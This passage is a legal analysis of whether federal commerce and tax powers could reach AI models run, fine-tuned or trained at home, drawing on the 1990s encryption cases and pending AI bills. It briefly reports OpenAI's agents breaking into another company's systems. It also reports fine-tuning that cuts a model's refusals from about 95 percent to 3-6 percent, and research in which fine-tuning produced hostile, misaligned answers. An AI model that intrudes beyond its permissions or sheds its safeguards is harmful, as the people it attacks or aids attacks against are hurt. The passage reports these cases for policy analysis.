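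Even so, this rule would be harder to defend than the ban on home stills. The government stresses that Congress restricted home stills only after years of failing to collect the tax, and a new tax on computing would have no such history. The new tax would also have to keep raising money, unlike the tax on silencers. And Chief Justice John Marshall warned in *McCulloch* that courts must strike down laws that use a listed power as a pretext for goals the Constitution doesn't entrust to Congress. If Congress passed a small tax on training and banned training at home, mainly because it worried about dangerous models, a court could reasonably see the tax as a pretext.

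The government would more naturally defend the rule under the commerce power, as a way to enforce Congress's regulation of the national AI market. It would then have to show that inspecting training sites and keeping training out of homes was a necessary and proper means of regulating that market. *McNutt* is a tax case, but it could still matter here because the Court may say how much proof the government needs that a measure is "necessary".

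### What each outcome would mean for home AI

The Court could uphold the ban on home stills because of alcohol's long history of tax evasion, as the Sixth Circuit did. A Supreme Court ruling on that ground would change almost nothing for AI, since computing has no comparable history.

If the justices instead uphold the ban because any reasonable connection to a tax is enough, Congress would have another way to regulate what people do at home. It could tax training and confine it to licensed sites, which would cover both a private fine-tune (case 2) and a small model trained from scratch (case 3). It could also tax offline use of a downloaded model (case 1). Because the government would not have to show that any of these activities affected interstate commerce, home users would lose what may be their best argument, that a model nobody else uses has no effect on a market.

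The Court could also strike down the ban narrowly, on the ground that forbidding a taxed activity does not help to collect the tax. Congress could not then use a tax to justify a ban on home training, but *Raich* would still apply, and the commerce question would be unchanged for cases 1 to 3.

If the Supreme Court rules narrowly, it would probably send Ream's case back to the Sixth Circuit, where a more important ruling could follow. The government could revive its commerce argument there, and the judges would have to apply *Raich* to decide whether Congress can forbid someone to make a lawful product at home for personal use. That situation is closer to private AI training than the cases about marijuana and machine guns, because people could not legally own those under federal law.

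The Court would weaken *Raich* if it struck down the ban and held that "necessary" requires a real connection, whichever power Congress is using. Justice Anthony Kennedy took a similar view in a separate opinion in *Comstock*, calling for "a demonstrated link in fact, based on empirical demonstration". The distillers may well ask for such a ruling, since their lawyer, Andrew Grossman, also represents Ream.

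*Raich* would still bind lower courts, and the justices are unlikely to overrule it in *McNutt*, because the question they took up does not cover it. But home users could argue that the government now needs evidence, such as how many people run private models instead of paying for a service, or how often private fine-tunes end up online. A hobbyist training a small model from scratch (case 3) would benefit most, because such a model rarely replaces anything companies sell.

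None of these outcomes would much help someone who uploads a fine-tuned model for others (case 4), because Congress can regulate the upload as a use of an interstate channel.

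## Did the government ever regulate private use of cryptography software?

The federal government has never required Americans to get permission to write, keep or run encryption software at home. In the 1990s it did require a license to export the software, and it treated posting a program on the internet as an export. Officials also considered restricting encryption inside the country, and in 1997 a House committee approved a bill to do so, but the bill did not become law.

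Encryption turns a readable message into scrambled text that only someone with the right key can read. Encryption software is a closer technical precedent for AI models than wheat, guns or whiskey because it costs almost nothing to copy, runs on an ordinary computer, and is used in private. It also worried security officials, who expected foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers to use it to hide messages from US intelligence agencies.

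### Software on the munitions list

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President decide which items are "defense articles" and control their import and export. In the early 1990s the State Department's list of these items, the US Munitions List, included tanks, military radar and software that could keep information secret. Anyone who wanted to export such software needed a license, and the Act barred courts from reviewing the decision to list an item.

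The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating him over the program's publication, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. Americans could legally run PGP on their own computers.

In December 1996 President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. The statute behind those rules had lapsed, so he kept them in force under emergency economic powers. Posting encryption software on a website counted as an export unless the author took precautions to keep people abroad from downloading it. Printed source code was exempt, though the government reserved the right to restrict pages that a computer could easily scan. PGP's supporters used the exemption to publish its code as books,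 which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a working program.

| Activity in 1997 | Did it need a federal license? |
|---|---|
| Writing, keeping or running encryption software in the US | No |
| Selling or giving it to another American in the US | No |
| Posting it where people abroad could download it | Yes, as an export |
| Sending it abroad on a diskette | Yes, except to Canada |
| Sending a book of printed source code abroad | No |

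All of these licensing rules depended on the federal government's authority over foreign trade and foreign affairs, so the government never had to argue that private use of encryption affected interstate commerce.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Three men challenged the export rules in court, all relying on the First Amendment. Their cases concerned source code, the text of a program in a language such as C. A program called a compiler translates source code into object code, the binary digits that a computer runs.

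In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed the source code for several encryption methods. The department said the book was outside its rules. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified it as a defense article.

Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld that decision in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. He then applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards. Under this test, a rule not aimed at the content of speech is valid if it is within the government's power, serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

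Karn did not dispute that the government had the power to control exports of encryption software. He argued that the methods on his diskette were already available abroad or weak enough for the National Security Agency to break. Richey answered that courts should not second-guess the President's foreign policy judgments. He also thought it rational to treat the diskette differently from the book, because a reader would have to type or scan the printed code before using it. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules changed.

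Daniel Bernstein did better, at least for a time. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a license to publish it. He wrote it partly to make a political point about the rules, which controlled encryption but not hash functions. A hash function turns an input into a short, fixed-length output, and Snuffle showed how to turn any suitable one into encryption in fewer than four printed pages of code.

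In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority that source code is "meant to be read and understood by humans" and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code can also control a computer. Fletcher thought this did not remove its protection as speech, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the government could not license speech because of what it made a machine do.

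The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. Courts allow such rules only with strict safeguards, and Fletcher found that this one had almost none. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The President had no deadline for deciding applications that reached him, and courts could not review a refusal. Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. It did not treat all software as expressive, and it did not decide whether object code is.

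Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that exporting source code was more like conduct than speech. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein used code to discuss ideas, but pointed out that most people wanted encryption software to encrypt things.

Fletcher's opinion is no longer precedent. The court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without a new ruling on the merits. Bernstein's challenge to the new rules ended in the trial court in 2003.

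The surviving opinion is the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a license for an electronic version if it contained controlled software.

Chief Judge Boyce Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. He wrote that courts should consider what the code does only when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly, although national security could outweigh free speech. Martin sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed this test, because the rules had just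 changed.

A rule change in January 2000 let people post publicly available encryption source code without an export license if they notified the government. Since 2021 they have had to notify it only about code that uses nonstandard cryptography. Published source code that uses standard cryptography is now outside the export rules, though other encryption products can still fall under them.

### The Clipper chip

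The government's main proposal for domestic encryption was the Clipper chip, announced in 1993. *The Metaphor Is the Key* (Froomkin, 1995) described it as a bargain in which the public would get strong encryption, certified by the National Security Agency, and the government would keep a copy of the key to every chip. Each device would send extra data with a conversation, and investigators with legal authority could use that data and the stored key to decrypt what was said.

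Buying a Clipper device was voluntary, and Americans could use any other encryption as long as it stayed in the country. They could also encrypt a message with another program before sending it through the chip. Investigators would discover this only after they had obtained the chip's key.

Froomkin saw that the voluntary scheme might become compulsory. If people rejected Clipper, the government could accept defeat or forbid encryption to which it had no key. He called the second option a "Digital Volstead Act", after the law that enforced Prohibition. The Clinton administration had considered such a ban before announcing that it would not propose one, though it added that it was not saying Americans had a right to unbreakable commercial encryption. FBI Director Louis Freeh said the voluntary policy would have to change if, in five years, agents were hearing only conversations they could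 not decipher.

A ban on private use of cryptography software would have needed a new statute. The Computer Security Act let the government set encryption standards only for federal computers, according to a 1994 Congressional Research Service memo that Froomkin cites.

The public rejected Clipper, and in 1996 Froomkin called it "late, unlamented" in *It Came From Planet Clipper*. The administration turned to software that stored spare keys with a third party, known as key escrow or key recovery, and used export licenses to encourage it. In a letter to Karn, the U.S. Department of Commerce mentioned special licensing treatment for "key recovery" products. A company that wanted to sell the same version at home and abroad therefore had a reason to build in key recovery for its American customers too.

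### The 1997 fight in Congress

The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill would originally have confirmed that Americans could use any encryption they liked, loosened the export rules and prohibited the government from making key recovery mandatory. The trade association CCIA (1997) and 16 other industry groups urged the House Judiciary Committee to pass it unamended.

The Justice Department wanted key recovery to become the worldwide norm. Robert S. Litt told a House subcommittee in 1997 that this could balance privacy, public safety and commercial needs (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). A week later, on September 11, the House Intelligence Committee approved a very different version of the bill by voice vote. The committee's substitute, printed in *House Report 105-108*, kept the bill's name but replaced its entire text.

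The new version would have banned encryption products that did not give law enforcement "immediate access" to the readable text. In an alert to an internet mailing list, someone who signed only as Jonah reported that selling encryption without this feature would become a crime.

By the end of the month, five House committees had approved conflicting versions. The chairman of the Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the House floor, opposed any version without mandatory access for law enforcement, a requirement many of the original sponsors would not accept. None of the versions became law.

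The mandatory version was the closest Congress came to regulating encryption in American homes, but it would have applied mainly to the products people could buy. In that way it resembled the federal rule on gun kits more than the ban on home-made machine guns.

### Did Congress have the power?

Froomkin gave the fullest contemporary answer. He imagined Congress requiring everyone who used strong encryption to give the government access to their keys after terrorists had used unbreakable encryption to plan an attack. He traced Congress's power to criminalize conduct to sources such as the Commerce Clause and the Necessary and Proper Clause, but did not ask whether they covered someone who encrypts a private diary. Later in the article, he wrote that the commerce power had come to cover "almost all economic transactions, no matter how local".

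Froomkin's summary was fair when he wrote it. It described the law as of January 1, 1995, nearly four months before the Supreme Court struck down the school-gun ban in *Lopez*. It also concerned economic transactions, and encrypting a diary is not obviously one.

His doubts were about individual rights. He concluded that private, noncommercial users probably had a Fourth Amendment right to refuse to hand over their keys and might have a First Amendment claim too. He was less sure about businesses, and even for private users he called the question "distressingly close". He also expected a court to be more willing to uphold mandatory access after a terrorist attack.

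After *Lopez*, some people raised the question of Congress's power. *The Digital Commerce Clause* (1996), a long post on a mailing list about cryptography, favored an older definition of commerce as trade and transport between states. Justice Thomas relied on a similar definition nine years later in his *Raich* dissent.

The argument that Congress lacked the power to act hardly figured in the main constitutional case against mandatory access. Kathleen Sullivan, a lawyer for Americans for Computer Privacy, testified in March 1998 before the Senate subcommittee responsible for the Constitution and federalism. Sullivan (1998), in *Privacy In The Digital Age*, objected on the grounds of free speech, unreasonable searches and self-incrimination, but did not dispute Congress's power.

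Her silence is weak evidence that Congress had that power. She was opposing requirements on companies that sold software across the country, and Congress plainly may regulate a national market. A programmer who wrote an encryption tool and never shared it would have had a better argument, especially between *Lopez* in 1995 and *Raich* in 2005. Congress never passed a law that such a programmer could challenge, so no court has ruled on whether it could ban the private use of encryption at home.

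### What carries over to model weights

The export rules show how the government can regulate software without regulating its use. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model for others (case 4) is doing what Zimmermann and Bernstein did, and an export rule could apply to the upload even if the uploader never meant to reach foreigners. Offline use, a private fine-tune and a small home-trained model (cases 1 to 3) are like the activities that the encryption rules did not restrict.

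Some of the objections also apply to open-weight models. Karn complained that his code was already available abroad, as would be any open-weight model that people had downloaded in other countries. Snuffle turned an unregulated tool into a regulated one. A fine-tuner might do the same to an unrestricted model by adding a small adapter, so a rule that covered only the finished model would be easy to get around.

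Sullivan also pointed out that telephone customers hand their conversations to a phone company, which the government can order to help with a wiretap, while people who encrypt their own messages keep sole control of the keys. The government can similarly put duties on the provider of a cloud chatbot, but running a model offline is much like encrypting one's own messages, because there is no provider to regulate.

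The speech rulings are harder to apply to model weights. Fletcher and Martin protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas. Nobody writes a model's weights, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Weights are closer to object code, whose protection Fletcher left undecided, and Nelson's objection that most people want the software for what it does applies more strongly to them. Whether the First Amendment protects weights on some other ground is still in dispute. However, the training scripts and other programs that a hobbyist writes are source code, and *Junger* would protect them as speech.

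The exemption for printed code would be of little use for AI models, because printing a 9-gigabyte model in hexadecimal, at two characters per byte, would take about six million pages of 3,000 characters each.

Leading AI models also cost far more to develop than encryption software did. A graduate student could write Snuffle alone, so the government had no small group of encryption developers to regulate. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so Congress could regulate new models through those companies. That would do little about weights already on people's computers, and as training gets cheaper, more people will be able to build capable models without those companies.

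## What national market and federal scheme could a rule on home AI use be part of?

The Supreme Court upheld the federal ban on home-grown marijuana partly because the drug had an interstate market and Congress had regulated that market comprehensively. Open-weight AI models also have a large national market, but Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on them. The leading bill in late 2026 would regulate the companies that train the most powerful models, but not most private use.

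### Companies that build on open models

Much of the recent evidence about the market comes from Congress. On November 20, 2026, Republican committee chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino released a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

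The investigation focused on Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the base model. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models.

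All three companies serve customers across the country, so their use of these models is plainly part of interstate commerce. The market is unusual because the models are often free. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreements with them, so their costs are in computing and engineering. These terms may change, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

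The chairmen concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. American developers have few open models to match them. In the most recent independent ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models.

### What the usage figures leave out

Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository for open models over the preceding year, according to the chairmen's report. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that in March 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that Chinese models dominated worldwide usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter. Developers have uploaded more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen to Hugging Face, according to the website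 AI Productivity, which appears to be summarizing the same commission's findings.

These figures show that the market is large, but they are a poor guide to how Americans use open models. The rankings are worldwide, and the downloads presumably are too. OpenRouter passes requests to models that companies host, so its rankings omit local use. A download may lead to years of use or to none, and automated systems can fetch the same file many times. The count of derived models includes only uploaded ones (case 4). None of these figures gives the open-weight share of American AI use. The OECD's finding that more than half of general-purpose models are open-weight does not give it either, because it counts models rather than users.

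The chairmen acknowledged that much of the use is "hard to track". Downloading a model creates no commercial relationship with its developer, and people can adapt the model, rename it and build it into other products. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes users who range from "bedroom tinkerers" to global firms and calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure.

The biggest gap is the number of purely private users, since no company sees offline use. Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama installations in July 2026, but they found only machines that strangers could reach over the internet, so the count is a poor proxy. DoorDash counted a use as non-trivial only if it cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving, which is more than many hobbyists would spend.

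In *Raich*, the government could estimate that California had more than 100,000 medical marijuana users. Congress has no comparable estimate for private AI use. A household survey could provide one, as could the makers of programs such as Ollama if they collected and published the right figures.

### What a household can run, and at what price

The best open models are usually too big for a home computer. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits per weight, it would take up about 336 gigabytes, the combined memory of fourteen 24-gigabyte graphics cards. Home users therefore mostly run much smaller models.

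Those smaller models have improved quickly. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, costing less than $2,500, could run open models as good as the best AI models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that developers may optimize small models for benchmarks, so the gap in everyday use could be longer.

The leading open models also trail the best closed ones. In April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House Select Committee on China, estimated that China's most advanced AI was about seven months behind America's. By November the two chairmen thought the lag had fallen below six months in some areas, particularly cybersecurity.

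Fine-tuning a small model costs little for someone who already owns a suitable graphics card. A card that draws 450 watts for ten hours uses 4.5 kilowatt-hours, or 90 cents of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Retraining a leading open model can cost thousands of dollars and usually requires rented machines. Someone who rents them is buying a service from a company, so the work no longer happens only at home.

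### Does private fine-tuning weaken safeguards?

Developers use training to make their models refuse dangerous requests, so anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the chairmen's report, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu at first refused roughly 95 percent of the requests in question. Retraining cut that to between 3 and 6 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. An American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the Zhipu model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The federal standards agency NIST called the Zhipu model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

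Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original gave none. Open-weight models showed a weaker version of the effect. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class.

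Other research suggests limits to what fine-tuning can add. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk level. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but did not greatly advance it.

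In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with ordinary safeguards could withstand. The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

Together, the studies suggest that fine-tuning removes a model's refusals more easily than it adds knowledge the model lacked. The danger of a private fine-tune (case 2) therefore depends largely on how capable the downloaded model already was. That makes the Zhipu result more worrying than the 2025 test of gpt-oss, although a refusal rate doesn't measure what a model is able to do.

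The chairmen also cited South Korea, where a hacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026. According to press accounts, the hacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence that cheap models can be used to do harm, but not that private fine-tuning caused the attack. No study described here measured how many home users remove safeguards or what they do afterwards.

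### No comprehensive federal statute

No federal law regulates AI models as fully as the Controlled Substances Act regulates drugs, from manufacture to possession. Federal AI statutes are narrower. The Take It Down Act of 2025, for example, targets intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. A 2020 law coordinates federal AI research and contains a definition of artificial intelligence that newer bills use.

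The FRONTIER Act is the bill that comes closest to a general framework, but it has not become law. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing the most advanced AI.

The executive branch has tried to regulate models through orders and export rules. In an October 2023 order, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

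Biden's order also called for a study of open weights, including the risks of people fine-tuning such models or removing their safeguards. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now. It found too little evidence either to justify limits or to rule them out permanently, and advised officials to keep monitoring the risks. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open models.

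In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule left out any weights that the public could download. In May, just before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill, also in January 2025, that came much closer to covering home use. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. An American who downloaded a DeepSeek model might have counted as an importer. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law. It would have relied mainly on Congress's power over foreign commerce, so its sponsors did not need to show that home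 use affects trade among the states.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. The bill turned one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into formal legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft, released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reads it as not applying after a model is deployed, which would leave out people who only run one.

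The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A home graphics card that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach that total, so a small model trained from scratch at home (case 3) falls far below the threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

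The duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Any developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified one, and must report serious safety incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed outside evaluator.

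Obernolte described the bill as aimed at "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

The bill is less clear about fine-tuners. The threshold counts operations from the original training run and from any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a hobbyist fine-tunes a downloaded model that already took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the finished model is over the threshold, even though the hobbyist contributed almost none of the computing. The better reading is probably that a frontier developer must have used that much computing itself, since the definition refers to an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" the required amount. A cautious lawyer would still want this written explicitly into the bill.

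Even on the stricter reading, the hobbyist would have few obligations while the model stayed at home. The duty to publish a report depends on deployment, which means making the model available to someone else in interstate or foreign commerce. Uploading the fine-tune (case 4) could trigger that duty, and violating it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The definition of a general-purpose model also covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". That wording works much like a jurisdictional element, although the government could argue that any downloaded model meets it.

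The bill's emergency powers come closest to reaching private users. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict work on a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to models that people made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning.

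But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted together with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them alone would probably be free to continue. The drafters therefore extended the power to derived models but not to everyone who has one.

The bill would also preserve state regulation of people who deploy and use AI, though it would block new state rules on developers' transparency, audits and incident reports where catastrophic risk is concerned, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A federal scheme that deliberately leaves use to the states is a weaker foundation for a federal rule on home use than a statute that covers the whole market.

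LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Other proposals

The White House published its own recommendations to Congress in March 2026. They followed a December 2025 executive order that raised concerns about how differing state laws affect interstate commerce, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

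That phrase could help the government defend a federal AI law, but it is an assertion in a policy paper, and Congress has not adopted it as a finding. The phrase also concerns AI development. On use, the framework says only that states should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it. The framework sets no threshold and does not mention open weights, fine-tuning or home users. It also advises Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, so a statute that followed it would look very different from the drug laws.

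In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk similar in scale to the risk in the FRONTIER Act.

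It would also have to persuade a federal judge, who would owe the Commerce Department no deference. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticized that requirement and the lack of licensing standards for evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). These accounts describe duties for AI companies but none for people who run or fine-tune a model at home.

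After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, House members unveiled a bill in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

| Measure | Main target | Threshold | Home users and fine-tuners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Companies training the largest models | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | No reporting duty; the order called for a study of risks from fine-tuning open models | Revoked in January 2025 |
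| January 2025 export rule | Exporters of closed weights | 10²⁶ operations | Open weights exempt | Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
| Hawley bill | Importers of Chinese AI | None | A download might count as an import | Not passed |
| White House framework | Advice to Congress | None | Not mentioned | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models | 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Private use mostly outside; an uploaded fine-tune is unclear | Pending in the House |
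| Anthropic draft | AI companies with frontier models | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, for blocking a model | No duties in published accounts | Under revision |

Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models than in controlling the people who use them. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would encourage their adoption and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The two House chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative, and they recommended a standard for recording where a model came from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Those restrictions would apply to agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators,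 but not to someone running Qwen on a home computer.

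## Does the aggregation principle reach models run, fine-tuned or trained at home?

Under *Raich* as it stands, Congress could probably regulate what people do with AI models at home if the rule were part of a law governing the national AI market. Congress has not passed such a law. Without one, the validity of a federal rule on private use or fine-tuning would depend on whether a court considered these activities economic in themselves, which is much less certain.

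### What lawyers have said about AI

The few lawyers who have applied the aggregation cases to AI have mostly considered companies and servers. *Constitutional Collision* (2026), a note from the law firm MBHB, makes the closest argument. It argues that people who use an AI model may send data to and from servers, which takes bandwidth and electricity, both commodities with a lawful interstate market. The firm concludes that courts may hesitate to give states separate power over AI.

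The argument is much weaker when the model runs offline, because it then uses no bandwidth, and a ten-hour fine-tune on a home graphics card uses about a dollar's worth of electricity. The argument is also too broad, since it would apply to any appliance that draws power from the grid. In *Raich*, Justice Stevens tied Congress's power over home marijuana growers to the marijuana market. On that reasoning, the electricity market might support a limit on how much power a computer draws, but probably not a rule about which software it runs.

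Other writers take Congress's power for granted. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* says the Commerce Clause clearly lets Congress stop states from enforcing AI laws, which the Senate declined to do in 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1. The Bet On It blog post *LLMs and SCOTUS* says it is hard to see how courts could justify any limit on regulating the AI industry after *Wickard*, unless the limit comes from the fact that these systems produce words. But someone running a free model alone at home, unlike an industry, sells nothing to the public.

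Frazier makes the main opposing argument, that Congress should govern the development of the most advanced models and state law should protect people from harm "at the point of use". Under that division, offline use (case 1) would belong to the states. A private fine-tune (case 2) is harder to place, because the same person develops the model and uses it. MBHB thinks the line between development and use is tenuous even for companies, because they use customers' conversations to update their models. Frazier's division also differs from *Raich*, in which Stevens held that Congress could regulate local use even where a state had chosen a different policy.

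### Is home AI use economic?

The government could defend a rule on home AI use by arguing that the activity is economic and, taken together, substantially affects interstate commerce. The Supreme Court upheld the loan-sharking law in *Perez* on that ground, and its reasoning did not depend on a wider scheme for regulating lending. The government could also argue that Congress cannot regulate the national market effectively without the rule. Justice Scalia's view was that such a rule can reach activity that isn't economic. The definition of "economic" therefore matters most while Congress has no wider scheme for regulating the AI market.

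Stevens defined economics as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities. Running a model looks like consumption, and fine-tuning or training one looks like production, if a court accepts that a model or its answers are a commodity. Companies sell access to models by the month and by the token, so something very similar has a market price. Oddly, the definition fits a small model trained from scratch (case 3) at least as well as the other cases, even though case 3 has the weakest connection to any market.

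In *Raich*, the Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that Angel Raich's caregivers gave her and that Diane Monson grew herself, so the fact that model weights are free may not protect a home user. Justice Stevens noted in a footnote that Raich had taken part in the illegal market herself and that Monson was willing to. Many people who run models at home have presumably paid for a cloud chatbot too, which makes it more plausible that home models replace paid ones.

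A better objection is that running a model doesn't use it up. When Filburn fed a bushel of wheat to his cows, nobody else could buy that bushel, but millions of people can download the same model weights without causing a shortage. Justice Jackson's worry that farmers might sell the wheat they had kept doesn't apply to an unmodified open-weight model, since anyone can already get it for free. But Jackson also reasoned that people who supply themselves buy less, and that is as true of chatbots as of wheat.

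Merely keeping weights on a disk is the hardest activity to call economic. Rehnquist, Scalia and Judge Kozinski all treated simple possession of guns or marijuana as noneconomic, though Scalia and Kozinski still upheld the bans before them.

The dissenters in *Raich* thought substitution proved nothing. Justice O'Connor wrote that a line based on whether private activity affects demand for market goods is "no line at all". Justice Thomas said the majority's definition would let the federal government regulate "quilting bees, clothes drives, and potluck suppers". Kunzelman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court agrees to review a Reconstruction-era ban on distilling spirits* that lawyers for the home distillers now give similar warnings about cooking, gardening and remote work. AI makes the problem worse because a general-purpose model can replace so many things. Someone who uses one at home may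 buy fewer chatbot subscriptions, translations, tutoring sessions and greeting cards. If all those lost sales count, the government can find a substantial effect in almost any use of a computer.

How the owner uses the model could also matter. Rosman and colleagues distinguish Filburn, who already sold wheat and operated under a federal quota, from a cook or a tailor working only for the family. A freelance programmer who runs a local model to write code for clients is closer to Filburn, who fed his wheat to animals and sold their milk. The programmer's use is connected with a commercial transaction even under the narrower test in *Lopez*. A hobbyist who chats with a model has a much better case against federal regulation.

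### How much would home use take from the market?

If two million Americans ran models at home instead of each paying $20 a month for a cloud chatbot, companies would lose $480 million a year (2,000,000 × $20 × 12). This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has counted private users or asked them what they would otherwise buy.

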